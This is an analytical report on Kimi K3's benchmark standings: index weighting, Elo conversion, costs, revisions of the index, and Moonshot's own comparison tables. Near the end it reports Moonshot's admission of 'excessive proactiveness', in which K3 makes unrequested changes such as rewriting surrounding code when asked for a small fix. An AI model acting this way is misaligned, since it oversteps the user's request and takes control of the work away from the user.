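| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | K3's score | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Produce documents, spreadsheets and other files for tasks from 44 occupations | 20% | 1,668 (Elo), converted to 58.4 | 11.7 |
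| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete 89 jobs on a command line | 16% | 85.0 | 13.6 |
| τ³-Bench Banking | Handle customers' requests at a financial company | 14% | about 33 (inferred) | 4.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer 2,158 expert-level questions without tools | 12% | 43.5 | 5.2 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Recall facts from many fields | 8% | 46 | 3.7 |
| SciCode | Write Python code for scientific problems | 8% | 58.7 | 4.7 |
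| GPQA Diamond | Answer 198 multiple-choice science questions | 6% | 93.5 | 5.6 |
| AA-LCR | Answer questions about sets of documents totalling some 100,000 tokens | 6% | 74.7 | 4.5 |
| CritPt | Solve 70 unpublished research problems in physics | 6% | 23.4 | 1.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Decline to answer instead of guessing wrongly | 4% | 49 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | | **57** |

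Artificial Analysis published the GDPval-AA and AA-Omniscience scores at launch. The Terminal-Bench, GPQA and CritPt scores come from Artificial Analysis' page on Kimi K3, which still lists them although the index no longer uses those tests. The other three known scores, for SciCode, AA-LCR and Humanity's Last Exam, come from Kimi K3's model card because Artificial Analysis has since changed how it grades those tests. The card's GPQA and CritPt scores match Artificial Analysis' exactly, so it is a reasonable substitute. The Humanity's Last Exam score is the least certain of the three because Moonshot may have used a different selection of the questions.

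The nine known rows add up to 52.3 points, so the other 4.7 must have come from the banking test, which implies a score of about 33 percent. Because Artificial Analysis rounds the total, the score could be anywhere from 30 to 37 percent. The table's total of 57 doesn't prove that the method works, because the banking score was calculated from it. The same calculation for a later version of the index, which has no missing scores, does match the published total, as shown further down.

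Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains how each test works. In the banking test, the model plays a customer-service agent with about 700 policy documents to search. It has to find the rule that applies, then change the customer's account in several steps. The score depends on what is in the company's database at the end, so even a well-argued reply gets no credit if the agent never opened the dispute the customer asked for. In Terminal-Bench, each job has its own set of checks, and the model gets credit only if it passes them all.

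### How an Elo rating became index points

In each GDPval-AA task, the model gets reference files, a computer for running code, and web search, and has up to 250 turns to produce the required files. There is no answer key, and an AI judge from a panel of three compares the result with another model's work on the same task, without knowing which model produced which. Many such comparisons give each model an Elo-style rating, as in the Arena ranking.

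A rating of 1,668 can't go into an average of percentages, so Artificial Analysis converts it first. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* gives the formula for version 4.1, and the label on Artificial Analysis' own chart in August shows the same one:

converted score = (Elo − 500) / 2,000

An Elo rating of 500 or less counts as zero, and a rating of 2,500 or more counts as one. K3's rating of 1,668 converts to (1,668 − 500) / 2,000 = 0.584. With a weight of 20 percent, this adds 11.7 points to K3's index score. Between those limits, every 100 Elo points add one index point.

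The conversion greatly shrinks the differences between models. In the launch-day ratings, K3 led Opus 4.8 by 68 points, enough for the judges to prefer its work about 60 percent of the time. That lead came to 0.7 points in the index.

K3's gain over Opus 4.8 from the most heavily weighted test may have been even smaller. The index uses the rating each model had when Artificial Analysis added it, so that a model's total doesn't change whenever a new competitor arrives. Opus 4.8's rating had fallen from 1,638 in June to 1,600 by K3's launch. GPT-5.5's had also fallen, by 37 points, and Fable 5's by 58. If the index still used the June rating for Opus 4.8, K3 gained only 0.3 points on it from this test.

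### How little separated third from fourth

K3's 57 and Opus 4.8's 56 are both rounded, so the real gap could have been anywhere from almost nothing to almost two points. Each of the 89 command-line jobs in Terminal-Bench is worth 0.18 index points and each of the 97 banking tasks 0.14, so a full point equals five or six command-line jobs or seven banking tasks. Artificial Analysis runs each command-line job three times and each banking task five times to reduce the influence of luck, but a different selection of tasks could easily have put Opus 4.8 ahead.

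K3 also didn't beat Opus 4.8 on every test. The model card has scores for both models on six of the nine tests, but Terminal-Bench can't be used for this comparison because the card gives K3 88.3 percent and Artificial Analysis measured 85.0. Among the other five, K3 led on GPQA, CritPt, AA-LCR and SciCode, which together put it about 1.1 index points ahead. It trailed on Humanity's Last Exam by 43.5 to 49.8, which reduced that lead by about 0.8 points. Adding GDPval-AA puts K3 roughly one point ahead, so the remaining tests must have more or less cancelled out.

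The ranking therefore depended on the weights. If Artificial Analysis had moved ten percentage points of weight from GDPval-AA to Humanity's Last Exam, a one-point lead for K3 would have disappeared. Either weighting is defensible, because GDPval-AA matters more to a company that wants a model to prepare reports, and the exam matters more to someone with hard academic questions.

### Strong results in office work

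K3's most convincing results were in what Artificial Analysis calls knowledge work, tasks that end with a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Its GDPval-AA rating of 1,668 was third, behind Fable 5 (1,760) and Sol (1,748) but well ahead of GLM-5.2 (1,514) and K2.6 (1,190). These ratings imply that the judges would prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 37 percent of the time.

Artificial Analysis sets the scale so that human experts' work has a rating of 1,000. K3's rating was 1,668, which would mean that the judges preferred its work to an expert's 98 percent of the time. But the judges are language models, and they may favor the thorough, tidy style of language models more than a client would. The rating therefore doesn't show that K3 was that much better than professionals at their jobs. The ratings are more useful for comparing models with each other.

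Two other results drew attention at launch, but neither counted toward the 57 because the tests were not part of version 4.1. One was first place on AutomationBench-AA, which is based on a benchmark from Zapier, a company that connects business software. Models have to carry out office routines in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. K3 scored 53 percent, which is the average share of a task's goals that it achieved, with a task counted as zero if the model did something forbidden. The share of tasks a model completes in full is usually much lower. GPT-6 Astra, which led this test in September with 68.5 percent, fully completed only 41.6 percent of the tasks.

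The other was second place on AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis built. Its tasks come from business projects that run for several weeks and include thousands of source files, such as emails, interview transcripts, spreadsheets and board papers. The model has no internet access and has to find the relevant information in the files. Judges check the result against a list of requirements and compare the quality of its analysis and presentation with other models' work. The three scores make up a combined rating.

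According to Artificial Analysis' 21 July report on Kimi K3, the model scored 1,543, behind Fable 5 (1,574), ahead of Sol (1,501), and well ahead of Opus 4.8 (1,347) and K2.6 (816). K3 met 51 percent of the requirements, compared with 56 percent for Fable 5 and about 42 percent for Sol. Its analysis was as good as Fable 5's, but its presentation was weaker, rated 1,471 to Sol's 1,660, so its reports tended to be sound but less polished. This is a little surprising because K3 had just come first in a ranking where appearance matters a lot. It suggests that skill in designing web pages doesn't fully carry over to slides and documents.

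Both tests use tasks that Artificial Analysis keeps private, so a developer can't train a model on them or adjust it until the score goes up. That makes these results some of the best evidence that K3's ability in office work was real. Moonshot could still have trained K3 on similar tasks, since part of Zapier's benchmark is public, but that would be ordinary preparation for the work customers want done. Favouritism among the judges probably didn't help K3 either, because the panel that checks the AA-Briefcase requirements has one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none from Moonshot.

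### Did K3 make up more answers than its predecessor?

AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and lets models decline to answer. K3 answered 46 percent of the questions correctly, up from 33 percent for K2.6. The hallucination rate rose from 39 to 51 percent. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. K3 had fewer of those questions, so its total number of wrong answers rose only slightly.

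The difference is easier to see with 100 questions:

| Out of 100 questions | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 33 | 46 |
| Wrong | about 26 | about 28 |
| Declined | about 41 | about 26 |

On AA-Omniscience, K3 gave almost the same number of wrong answers as K2.6, but it attempted about 15 more questions and got most of the additional ones right. When K3 gave an answer, it was right about 63 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for K2.6. The benchmark's overall score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, rose from +6 for K2.6 to +18 for K3.

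K3's higher hallucination rate still gives users less reason to trust a confident reply about an obscure subject. When K2.6 couldn't answer a question correctly, it declined to answer about three times out of five, while K3 did so only about half the time. The hallucination rate also rose from 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 50 percent for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released a week after K3.

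The gain in accuracy raised the index score by about one point, and the rise in the hallucination rate lowered it by about half a point.

### What K3 cost per task

K3 cost an average of $0.94 per index task. Artificial Analysis calculates this from the cost of the input and output tokens used across the tests, including the discount for cached input. This average is a better guide to a user's bill than the list price.

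| Model | Index score | Cost per index task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $0.99 |
| Grok 4.5 | 54 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | $0.04 |

K3 cost about half as much to run as Opus 4.8 and a third as much as Fable 5. It was only 10 percent cheaper than Sol, a small saving given that it scored two points lower. K3's list prices are 40 to 50 percent below Sol's, so it must have used more tokens per task or benefited less from the discount. Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, scored three points lower than K3 for a third of the cost. K3 also cost about three times as much to run as GLM-5.2, the next-best open-weight model.

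K3 used about 132 million output tokens for the nine tests, 21 percent fewer than K2.6. But its price per output token was almost four times K2.6's, so its output still cost much more.

K3's cost was much higher on the long projects in AA-Briefcase, averaging $10.57 per task, about ten times as much as K2.6 and more than Opus 4.8. K3 took 83 turns and wrote 120,000 tokens per task, while Fable 5 took 67 turns and Sol took 50. At K3's list price, that many output tokens cost only $1.80, so most of the bill must have been for input. In each turn, the service has to process the growing record of everything the model has read and done, which adds up even at a 90 percent discount.

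K3 also took an average of 56 minutes per AA-Briefcase task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5 and nearly four times as long as Grok 4.5. Artificial Analysis attributed this to the many turns, the larger output and the slow speed of Moonshot's own service. Other companies have offered K3 since Moonshot published the weights, and a faster service would shorten the wait. An hour makes no difference to someone who starts a task in the evening and reads the report the next morning, but it would be a serious drawback for anyone who wants to correct a draft several times in an afternoon.

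### Why the same model later scored 44

By October, K3's score on the index was 44, although the model had not changed. Artificial Analysis had revised the index several times, first with a small correction that raised scores and then with harder tests that lowered them.

The correction came on 6 August with version 4.1.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade three of the tests, because a newer model agreed well with human graders. It also adopted a new edition of the banking test, which fixed errors in how the old one had scored agents that recovered from mistakes. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but K3 probably gained more. K3 scored 46 percent on the new banking test, well above the 33 percent implied by its launch result. This increase came from the corrected scoring, not from any improvement in K3. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam became 46.9.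 With those two figures, the calculation from the table gives a little over 59 points. Better grading of AA-LCR could have brought K3 to 60.

On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 of its index, which added two tests, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. GDP.pdf asks questions about long professional documents, and an answer counts only if it satisfies every item on an expert's checklist. Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, on which the best models all scored above 90 percent. It also doubled the weight of private tests to 40 percent, to make it harder for developers to tune their models to the index.

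Later that month, Artificial Analysis released version 4.3, which replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the much harder Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the banking test with AutomationBench-AA. These changes brought the weight of private tests to 45 percent. K3's score of 44 comes from version 4.3.2, a small revision, and appears in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*. The table uses the same method as before to compare where K3's points came from in July and in the later version.

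| Test | Points in version 4.1 | Points in version 4.3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (2.1, then 4.0) | 13.6 | 1.3 |
| GDPval-AA | 11.7 | 5.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 5.6 | removed |
| τ³-Bench Banking | 4.7 | removed |
| AA-Briefcase | – | 7.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | – | 2.9 |
| GDP.pdf | – | 2.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, SciCode, AA-LCR, CritPt and AA-Omniscience | 21.4 | 24.5 |
| **Total** | **57** | **43.5** |

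All the scores in the right-hand column come from Artificial Analysis and add up to 43.5, consistent with the published 44. K3 earned fewer points from GDPval-AA mainly because Artificial Analysis had halved that benchmark's weight.

The biggest change by far was in Terminal-Bench, where K3 passed 85 percent of the tasks in version 2.1 but only 12.6 percent in version 4.0. If it had passed 85 percent of the new tasks too, its index score would have been about 51. Every model did worse on version 4.0, but K3 fell further than its rivals. On version 2.1, Claude Opus 5 scored 89 percent, only four points more than K3. On version 4.0, Opus 5 scored 49 percent, about four times K3's score, and Sol scored 39.9 percent, about three times K3's score.

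The old test may have been too easy to show how far K3 was behind on difficult tasks, or Moonshot may have prepared K3 unusually well for the kind of task it contained. Artificial Analysis also changed the harness, which can affect models differently. The first explanation is the simplest, because the leading models all scored between 85 and 89 percent on the old test, too narrow a range to distinguish them. Whatever the cause, K3's 13.6 points from Terminal-Bench in July, the largest single part of its score, overstated how well it compared with the best American models at command-line work.

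The scores of the models above K3 fell almost as much as its own, with Fable 5 going from 60 to 50 and Sol from 59 to 47. Most of K3's 13-point drop therefore came from the stricter scale, though its distance from Sol grew from two points to three and its distance from Fable 5 from three to six. Raschka (2026) notes in *AA Intelligence Index* that scores from different versions can differ because the tests changed as well as because the models did. K3's 57 in July therefore doesn't show that it was better than GPT-6 Astra, which led in September with 53. Costs from different versions aren't directly comparable either. K3's average cost per task rose from $0.94 to $2.00, largely because the newer tests involve longer tasks.

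### Why K3 lost third place

K3 fell in the ranking for a different reason, the release of stronger models. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 entered in first place with 61 points (Artificial Analysis, *Opus 5*, 2026), moving K3 from third to fourth. The index was still at version 4.1, and K3 still had 57 points.

By version 4.3 of the index, K3 was seventh at best. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 53 points each, followed by Opus 5 with 51, Fable 5 with 50, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with 48 and Sol with 47. Fable 5 and Sol had been ahead of K3 from the start, and the other four came out after K3. Revisions to the index changed the gaps between Fable 5, Sol and K3 but not their order. Moonshot fell from third to fifth among companies by early September, because Meta and SpaceXAI overtook it.

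K3's cost advantage had also shrunk. At its highest setting, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored seven points more than K3 but cost almost three times as much per task. At medium effort, Opus 5 scored 45 points at $2.19 per task and was somewhat faster than K3, which scored 44 points at $2.00 per task. Unlike Opus 5, K3 was available for anyone to download, and it still led the open-weight models together with the newer GLM-5.3.

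In October, Artificial Analysis moved to version 5.0, which replaced or updated most of the remaining tests, and in November to version 5.0.1, which corrected the grading of one test. Its Japanese page on Kimi K3 shows a score of 17 on version 5.0.1, but that is for the low effort setting, which scored 34 on version 4.3.2. K3 at max effort, which scored 57 and 44 on earlier versions, has no total on the current one. Artificial Analysis has run it on most of the new tests, and using its low-effort results for the rest gives an estimate of about 28, which is probably a little too low.

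K3 is unlikely to get an official score at max now. Artificial Analysis marks the model as deprecated, measures its speed less often, and recommends K3.1 Pro instead.

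## How did Kimi K3 compare with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in Moonshot's own tests?

In the results table that Moonshot published on 16 July, Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 rows, and higher than GPT-5.5 on 30 of the 34 rows that include it. It led both models on all eight coding rows. Most of its leads were modest, with a median of 3.2 points over Opus 4.8 and about 2.4 points over GPT-5.5 on the rows scored out of 100. Artificial Analysis, using a different set of tests, scored K3 one point above Opus 4.8 and two above GPT-5.5.

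Kimi's launch post described K3 as "consistently outperforming" every tested model except Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Constellation Research's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3* reported that the company called K3 "on par" with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Constellation Research thought K3 might be narrowing the gap between open and closed models, if Moonshot's benchmarking was correct. "On par" slightly understates K3's results, since it won many of the comparisons, but it conveys how close the scores typically were better than "consistently outperforming" does.

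The table below has thirteen of the 35 rows, including all five on which K3 trailed Opus 4.8.

| Test | What the model has to do | K3 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Add features to existing open-source programs or fix their faults | 67.5 | 59.0 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| ProgramBench | Rebuild a program from its behaviour and documentation | 77.8 | 71.9 | 70.8 | 76.8 | 77.6 |
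| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete jobs on a command line | 88.3 | 84.6 | 83.4 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| FrontierSWE | Carry out open-ended technical projects lasting hours or tens of hours | 81.2 | 66.7 | 64.9 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| SWE-Marathon | Build or rewrite a large piece of software | 42.0 | 40.0 | 14.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 91.2 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | Finish errands that involve several different programs | 73.2 | 76.2 | 73.5 | 77.9 | 74.9 |
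| APEX-Agents | Do long assignments from banking, consulting and law | 37.6 | 39.4 | 38.5 | 43.3 | 39.9 |
| OfficeQA Pro | Answer questions from a large collection of PDF documents | 63.3 | 63.9 | 60.9 | 69.9 | 63.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level questions without tools | 43.5 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer the same questions with tools | 56.0 | 57.9 | 52.2 | 63.0 | 58.0 |
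| MathVision | Solve maths problems that include a picture | 94.3 | 86.7 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| PerceptionBench | Make out basic visual details in images | 58.5 | 47.2 | 55.8 | 57.2 | 59.7 |

### The count by group

Moonshot sorted the rows into four groups. Each cell in the next table gives the number of rows on which K3 scored higher than the rival, then the number on which it scored lower.

| Group | Rows | Against Opus 4.8 | Against GPT-5.5 | Against Fable 5 | Against Sol |
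|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 8–0 | 8–0 | 3–5 | 6–2 |
| Agentic and office work | 12 | 9–3 | 9–2 | 5–7 | 7–4 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 3 | 1–2 | 2–0, 1 tie | 1–2 | 0–3 |
| Vision | 12 | 12–0 | 11–0, 1 tie | 3–8, 1 tie | 6–5, 1 tie |
| **All rows** | **35** | **30–5** | **30–2, 2 ties** | **12–22, 1 tie** | **19–14, 1 tie** |
| All rows, with gaps of a point or less as ties | 35 | 27–4 | 24–0 | 6–19 | 14–11 |

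GPT-5.5 and Sol have one row fewer because Moonshot had no score for either on DeepSearchQA, a test of web research.

The 35 rows come from 30 tests. Humanity's Last Exam and four of the vision tests appear twice, once with tools and once without, so a model that does well on one of them can get two wins. Moonshot built three of the tests itself, and K3 beat both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on all three. Without those three, K3 still leads Opus 4.8 by 27 wins to 5 and GPT-5.5 by 27 to 2.

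The last row of the table uses a one-point threshold as a rough correction for luck. The threshold is arbitrary, and on a test with few tasks, luck can produce a much larger gap. Applying it does change the comparison with GPT-5.5, which was never more than a point ahead of K3 but was within a point of it on ten of the 34 rows.

### Coding

DeepSWE tests changes to large programs that other people wrote, which Arena's votes on web pages don't cover. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks across 91 active open-source projects and five programming languages. One task is to let commands built with a toolkit called Cliffy load their settings from a file. Datacurve, the company behind the test, wrote the tasks from scratch instead of copying past changes to those projects, so the solutions are unlikely to be in a model's training data. Hand-written checks test what the finished program does,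 so any working solution can pass. K3 scored 8.5 points higher than Opus 4.8 but only half a point higher than GPT-5.5.

In ProgramBench, the model has to work out the design of a whole program. It gets a working copy of an existing program and the documentation, and must write new code that behaves the same way (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026, *ProgramBench*). Automatically generated tests compare only the behaviour of the two programs, so the model can organise its code however it likes. K3 came first among all six models with 77.8, 0.2 points ahead of Sol.

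This was a big change from Moonshot's previous release. In June, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* reported that K2.7 Code scored 53.6 on ProgramBench, about 10 points behind Opus 4.8 and more than 15 behind GPT-5.5. A month later, K3 was 5.9 points ahead of Opus 4.8 and 7 ahead of GPT-5.5. On the three other tests that appear in both of Moonshot's tables, K2.7 Code was also behind both American models, and K3 was ahead of both.

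K3's largest lead in the table was on SWE-Marathon, where it scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 14. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduced the test in *SWE-Marathon* with 20 very large jobs, such as writing a C compiler or building a spreadsheet program like Excel. They estimate that a human expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each, while the model gets two to ten hours. For the C compiler, 896 tests compare its results with those of gcc, an established compiler. For the spreadsheet, a second AI agent also tries the interface, and the lower of the two results counts, so a program that calculates correctly but is unpleasant to use still fails.

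K3's 28-point lead over GPT-5.5 may partly reflect different test versions. Moonshot ran K3 on an adjusted version of the tasks but gives no source for GPT-5.5's score of 14, which may come from the original version. In Desai and colleagues' own runs, which included GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, no model solved more than 30 percent of the tasks. K3 led Opus 4.8, which Moonshot ran itself, by two points.

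FrontierSWE is the only coding test on which K3 was far ahead of both models. K3 scored 81.2, compared with 66.7 for Opus 4.8 and 64.9 for GPT-5.5, and was also almost 10 points ahead of Sol. Moonshot used a version with 17 projects. LLM Stats' *FrontierSWE* lists the subjects as systems optimisation, large-scale code construction and applied machine-learning research. It describes the result as a "dominance score", so K3's 81.2 doesn't mean that it completed 81 percent of the projects.

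The name suggests that a model's score depends on how it compares with the other models on the list, and GLM-5.2's results support this. LLM Stats gives GLM-5.2 a score of 74.4, while Moonshot, which recalculated the scores on launch day, gives it 67.3. A relative score would fall in this way when stronger models were added to the list. K3 was probably well ahead of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on these long projects, but 14.5 points on this scale can't be compared with 14.5 points on DeepSWE. With only 17 projects, two or three unusually good results could also account for much of the lead.

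K3 scored 1.2 points higher than Opus 4.8 on Kimi Code Bench 2.0, Moonshot's in-house test. The test has 80 tasks, according to the Kimi K3 model card, so this lead is equivalent to one task.

### Office work and web research

K3 beat both models on the two office-work tests that Moonshot took from Artificial Analysis, and on most of the others. Among web tasks, its clearest lead over both was on BrowseComp, where it scored about 7 points higher than either. On SpreadsheetBench 2, K3 scored 34.8, Opus 4.8 scored 31.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 29.1. K3's score was the highest of all six models but still low, so none of them could be trusted to handle a company's accounts unsupervised.

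Some of the other leads were tiny. On MCP Atlas, which tests whether a model can choose and use the right outside services to answer a request, K3 scored 84.2 and Opus 4.8 scored 83.6. Moonshot used 500 tasks, so the difference is about three tasks.

Three of K3's five losses to Opus 4.8 were in this group. It lost by 3 points on Toolathlon, by 1.8 on APEX-Agents and by 0.6 on OfficeQA Pro. GPT-5.5 also beat it on the first two, by less than a point each time. In OfficeQA Pro, the model receives a whole collection of PDFs as page images with no machine-readable text, according to Kimi's later version of the launch post. It has to find the right page and read the figures from the image. Moonshot's table of 27 July raised K3's scores on Toolathlon and APEX-Agents to just above those of Opus 4.8.

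The three tests K3 lost have a lot in common with the ones it won, so it's hard to infer a weakness from the losses. K3 was good at office work, about as good as Opus 4.8 and usually a little better.

### Expert questions and images

K3 clearly lost only on Humanity's Last Exam, where it scored 6.3 points lower than Opus 4.8 without tools. The exam has more than 2,000 questions, so the margin of error for the gap between two models is about 3 points, and a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

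With tools, the gap shrank to 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. Tools raised K3's score by 12.5 points and Opus 4.8's by 8.1. One possible explanation is that K3 had less specialised knowledge but could look up much of what it lacked. But tools can also help with calculations, and the two scores alone can't separate these effects. On GPQA Diamond, the older science test, K3 tied with GPT-5.5 at 93.5 and beat Opus 4.8 by 2.5 points.

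K3 beat Opus 4.8 on every vision test, often by a wide margin. It led by 11.3 points on PerceptionBench, an in-house test, and by 11.9 on WorldVQA, in which a model must identify what a picture shows. On MathVision it led by 7.6 points, but only by 0.7 when both models could write and run Python code. Opus 4.8 seems to have been much worse than K3 at solving these problems directly, but almost as good when it could use a program to calculate or process the image.

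GPT-5.5 was much closer to K3 in vision. K3 led on eleven of the twelve rows, but five of those leads were a point or less. On MMMU-Pro, which asks university-level questions with images, K3 scored 81.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 81.2. WorldVQA was again the exception, with a wide gap between K3 at 51.0 and GPT-5.5 at 38.5.

### When does a thin margin mean anything?

K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE and GPT-5.5 scored 67.0. Whether such a small lead is meaningful depends mainly on how many tasks the test has and how many times each model attempts them.

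Datacurve runs each model four times on the 113 tasks, for a total of 452 attempts. A lead of 67.5 to 67.0 is therefore a difference of two successful attempts, 305 against 303.

To see how far luck could move such a score, Desai and colleagues use the standard error, a measure of how much a result typically varies by chance:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

When the share of successful attempts, p, is 0.67 and the number of attempts, n, is 452, the standard error is 0.022, or 2.2 points. Both scores are uncertain, so the gap between them has a larger standard error of 2.2 × √2, or about 3.1 points. The 95 percent range extends about twice that far on each side of the measured gap. K3's true score could therefore be anywhere from about 6 points below GPT-5.5's to about 7 points above it.

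If every attempt were independent, distinguishing a half-point lead from chance would take about 68,000 attempts per model, or 600 runs of the whole test. It is therefore reasonable to treat the two models as tied on DeepSWE.

The same calculation gives a range of about 2 to 15 points for K3's 8.5-point lead over Opus 4.8, so the lead is probably real.

Datacurve's margins of error lead to the same conclusion. *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*, a forum post by theanonymousone (2026), linked to the 20 June leaderboard, which listed GPT-5.5 at 67 percent, plus or minus 6 points, and Opus 4.8 at 59 percent, plus or minus 2. K3's score was well inside GPT-5.5's range and far above Opus 4.8's.

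Repeated runs reduce the effect of a lucky or unlucky attempt, but the tasks stay the same. If the 113 tasks include several that suit K3, it will do well on them in every run. This matters most for SWE-Marathon, which has only 20 tasks. Five attempts at each, the number Desai and colleagues used, would make 100 attempts, and K3's lead over Opus 4.8 would equal two of those attempts. K3's 28-point lead over GPT-5.5 would be about twice its standard error even if repeated attempts added no information and only the 20 tasks counted. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for that lead, but it is still uncertain which version of the test was used for GPT-5.5.

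Moonshot ran most of the vision tests three times and averaged the results. *JFinBench*, the Japanese financial exam benchmark, gives a rough idea of how much K3's scores vary between runs. Over three runs, the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.9 points, depending on the harness. If the vision scores varied by about as much, K3's 0.4-point lead over GPT-5.5 on MMMU-Pro would be too small to distinguish from chance, but its 12.5-point lead on WorldVQA would not.

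### Fable 5, Sol and Moonshot's own reservations

K3 scored lower than Fable 5 on 22 of 35 rows, with a median deficit of 1.6 points, which is consistent with Moonshot's statement that K3 was behind. Half of K3's 12 wins were by a point or less. Its largest win, 7 points on SWE-Marathon, came on the test where Fable 5 had handed a third of the tasks to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's largest wins were on Humanity's Last Exam, by 9.8 points without tools and 7 with them, and on OfficeQA Pro, by 6.6.

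Moonshot wrote that K3 also trailed Sol, but in Moonshot's own table K3 was ahead on 19 rows and behind on 14. Without the vision tests, K3 was still ahead on 13 rows and behind on 9. The median gap was 0.2 points in K3's favour. From the table alone, the two models look equal, or K3 looks slightly better.

Moonshot didn't explain how it reached its overall judgement. Sol won all three reasoning rows, and it led by 5.5 points on DeepSWE and by 80 Elo points on GDPval-AA, the office-work test with the most weight in the Artificial Analysis index. That index also put Sol two points ahead overall. A simple count of wins doesn't reflect any of this, because it gives K3's 0.1-point win on OfficeQA Pro the same weight as its 5.5-point loss on DeepSWE. Moonshot also had a strong commercial reason to call K3 equal to Sol if it believed so. Its admission that K3 trails Sol is probably more reliable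 than the count.

The launch post ends by listing three limitations, including "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and Sol. Moonshot gives no details. The other two limitations are more specific problems that most benchmarks would miss.

The first is that K3's work may become "highly unstable" if a harness leaves out part of its earlier reasoning, or if a user switches to K3 from another model mid-session. Moonshot trained K3 to work with a full record of its reasoning in a session, and recommends a harness known to be compatible, such as its own Kimi Code. Testers normally start each task afresh in a harness that works, so the scores are little guide to how K3 performs when a programmer switches to it partway through a session.

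The second is what Moonshot calls "excessive proactiveness". When K3 runs into a small problem or an unclear instruction, it may make an unexpected decision for the user. For example, when asked for a small repair, it might also rewrite the surrounding code. Moonshot attributes this to training that emphasised long and difficult tasks, and advises users to give K3 explicit limits in its standing instructions. Long benchmarks such as SWE-Marathon favour the same habit, because the model has nobody to ask and gets no credit for stopping to check what the user meant.

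### Chips, compilers and other showcase projects

The launch post also describes several large projects that K3 carried out. In the one most like a benchmark, each model had up to 24 hours in an identical test environment to speed up four GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculations on AI chips. The tests used chips from NVIDIA and another maker. Moonshot reports that K3 was competitive with Fable 5 and did much better than Opus 4.8, Sol and GPT-5.5.

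These results are useful evidence about K3's skill at kernel work, which matters to AI companies. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of its team's kernel work late in the model's development. But Moonshot chose the tasks, and there were only four, which included the two main components of K3's own architecture. Moonshot also accepted small losses of numerical precision, within a limit it set. The ranking might have been different with other kernels and another evaluator.

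In the second project, K3 wrote MiniTriton, a compiler that turns a programmer's code into instructions for a GPU. It is a small version of Triton, a widely used compiler. Moonshot reports that on the benchmarks MiniTriton supports, programs compiled with it ran about as fast as those compiled with Triton, or faster. MiniTriton also handled a complete training run of a small language model, and the training went almost exactly as it should. This is a good check, because serious faults in the compiler would probably have spoiled the run.

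K3 also designed a computer chip in one 48-hour run without human help. K3 used freely available design tools and a component library for 45-nanometre chips, a manufacturing generation from the late 2000s. The chip is meant to run a tiny language model with the same architecture as K3. It measures 4 square millimetres and has 1.46 million standard cells (the ready-made circuits from which designers build chips). Nobody had made the chip, but in simulation it produced more than 8,700 tokens per second. Moonshot calls the chip an early proof of concept.

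In another project, K3 reproduced known relations between how neutron stars spin, how they deform and how their mass is distributed. It read more than 20 papers, tested over 300 models of the matter inside the stars and found inconsistencies in published formulas. Moonshot says this took about two hours and would take an experienced researcher one or two weeks.

The compiler, the chip and the astrophysics project are demonstrations that Moonshot chose to publish. It doesn't report how many attempts K3 needed or how many other projects failed. No other model attempted the same work, so the demonstrations can't show whether K3 was better than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Unlike a score of 67.5, they do show how large a job K3 could finish at least once, but a company that wanted to use K3 for chip design would also need to know how often it succeeds.

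## Were Moonshot's comparisons like for like?

Moonshot's comparisons were only partly like for like. On most coding tests, Kimi K3 ran in Moonshot's own harness while its rivals ran in others. Safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also kept those models from doing some of the tasks themselves. But the mismatches didn't all favour K3, and its score changed by less than four points wherever a second result from a different setup is available. After these checks, K3 still leads Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overall, but its three coding wins over Fable 5 no longer hold, and its coding lead over Sol looks smaller.

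### Who ran which test

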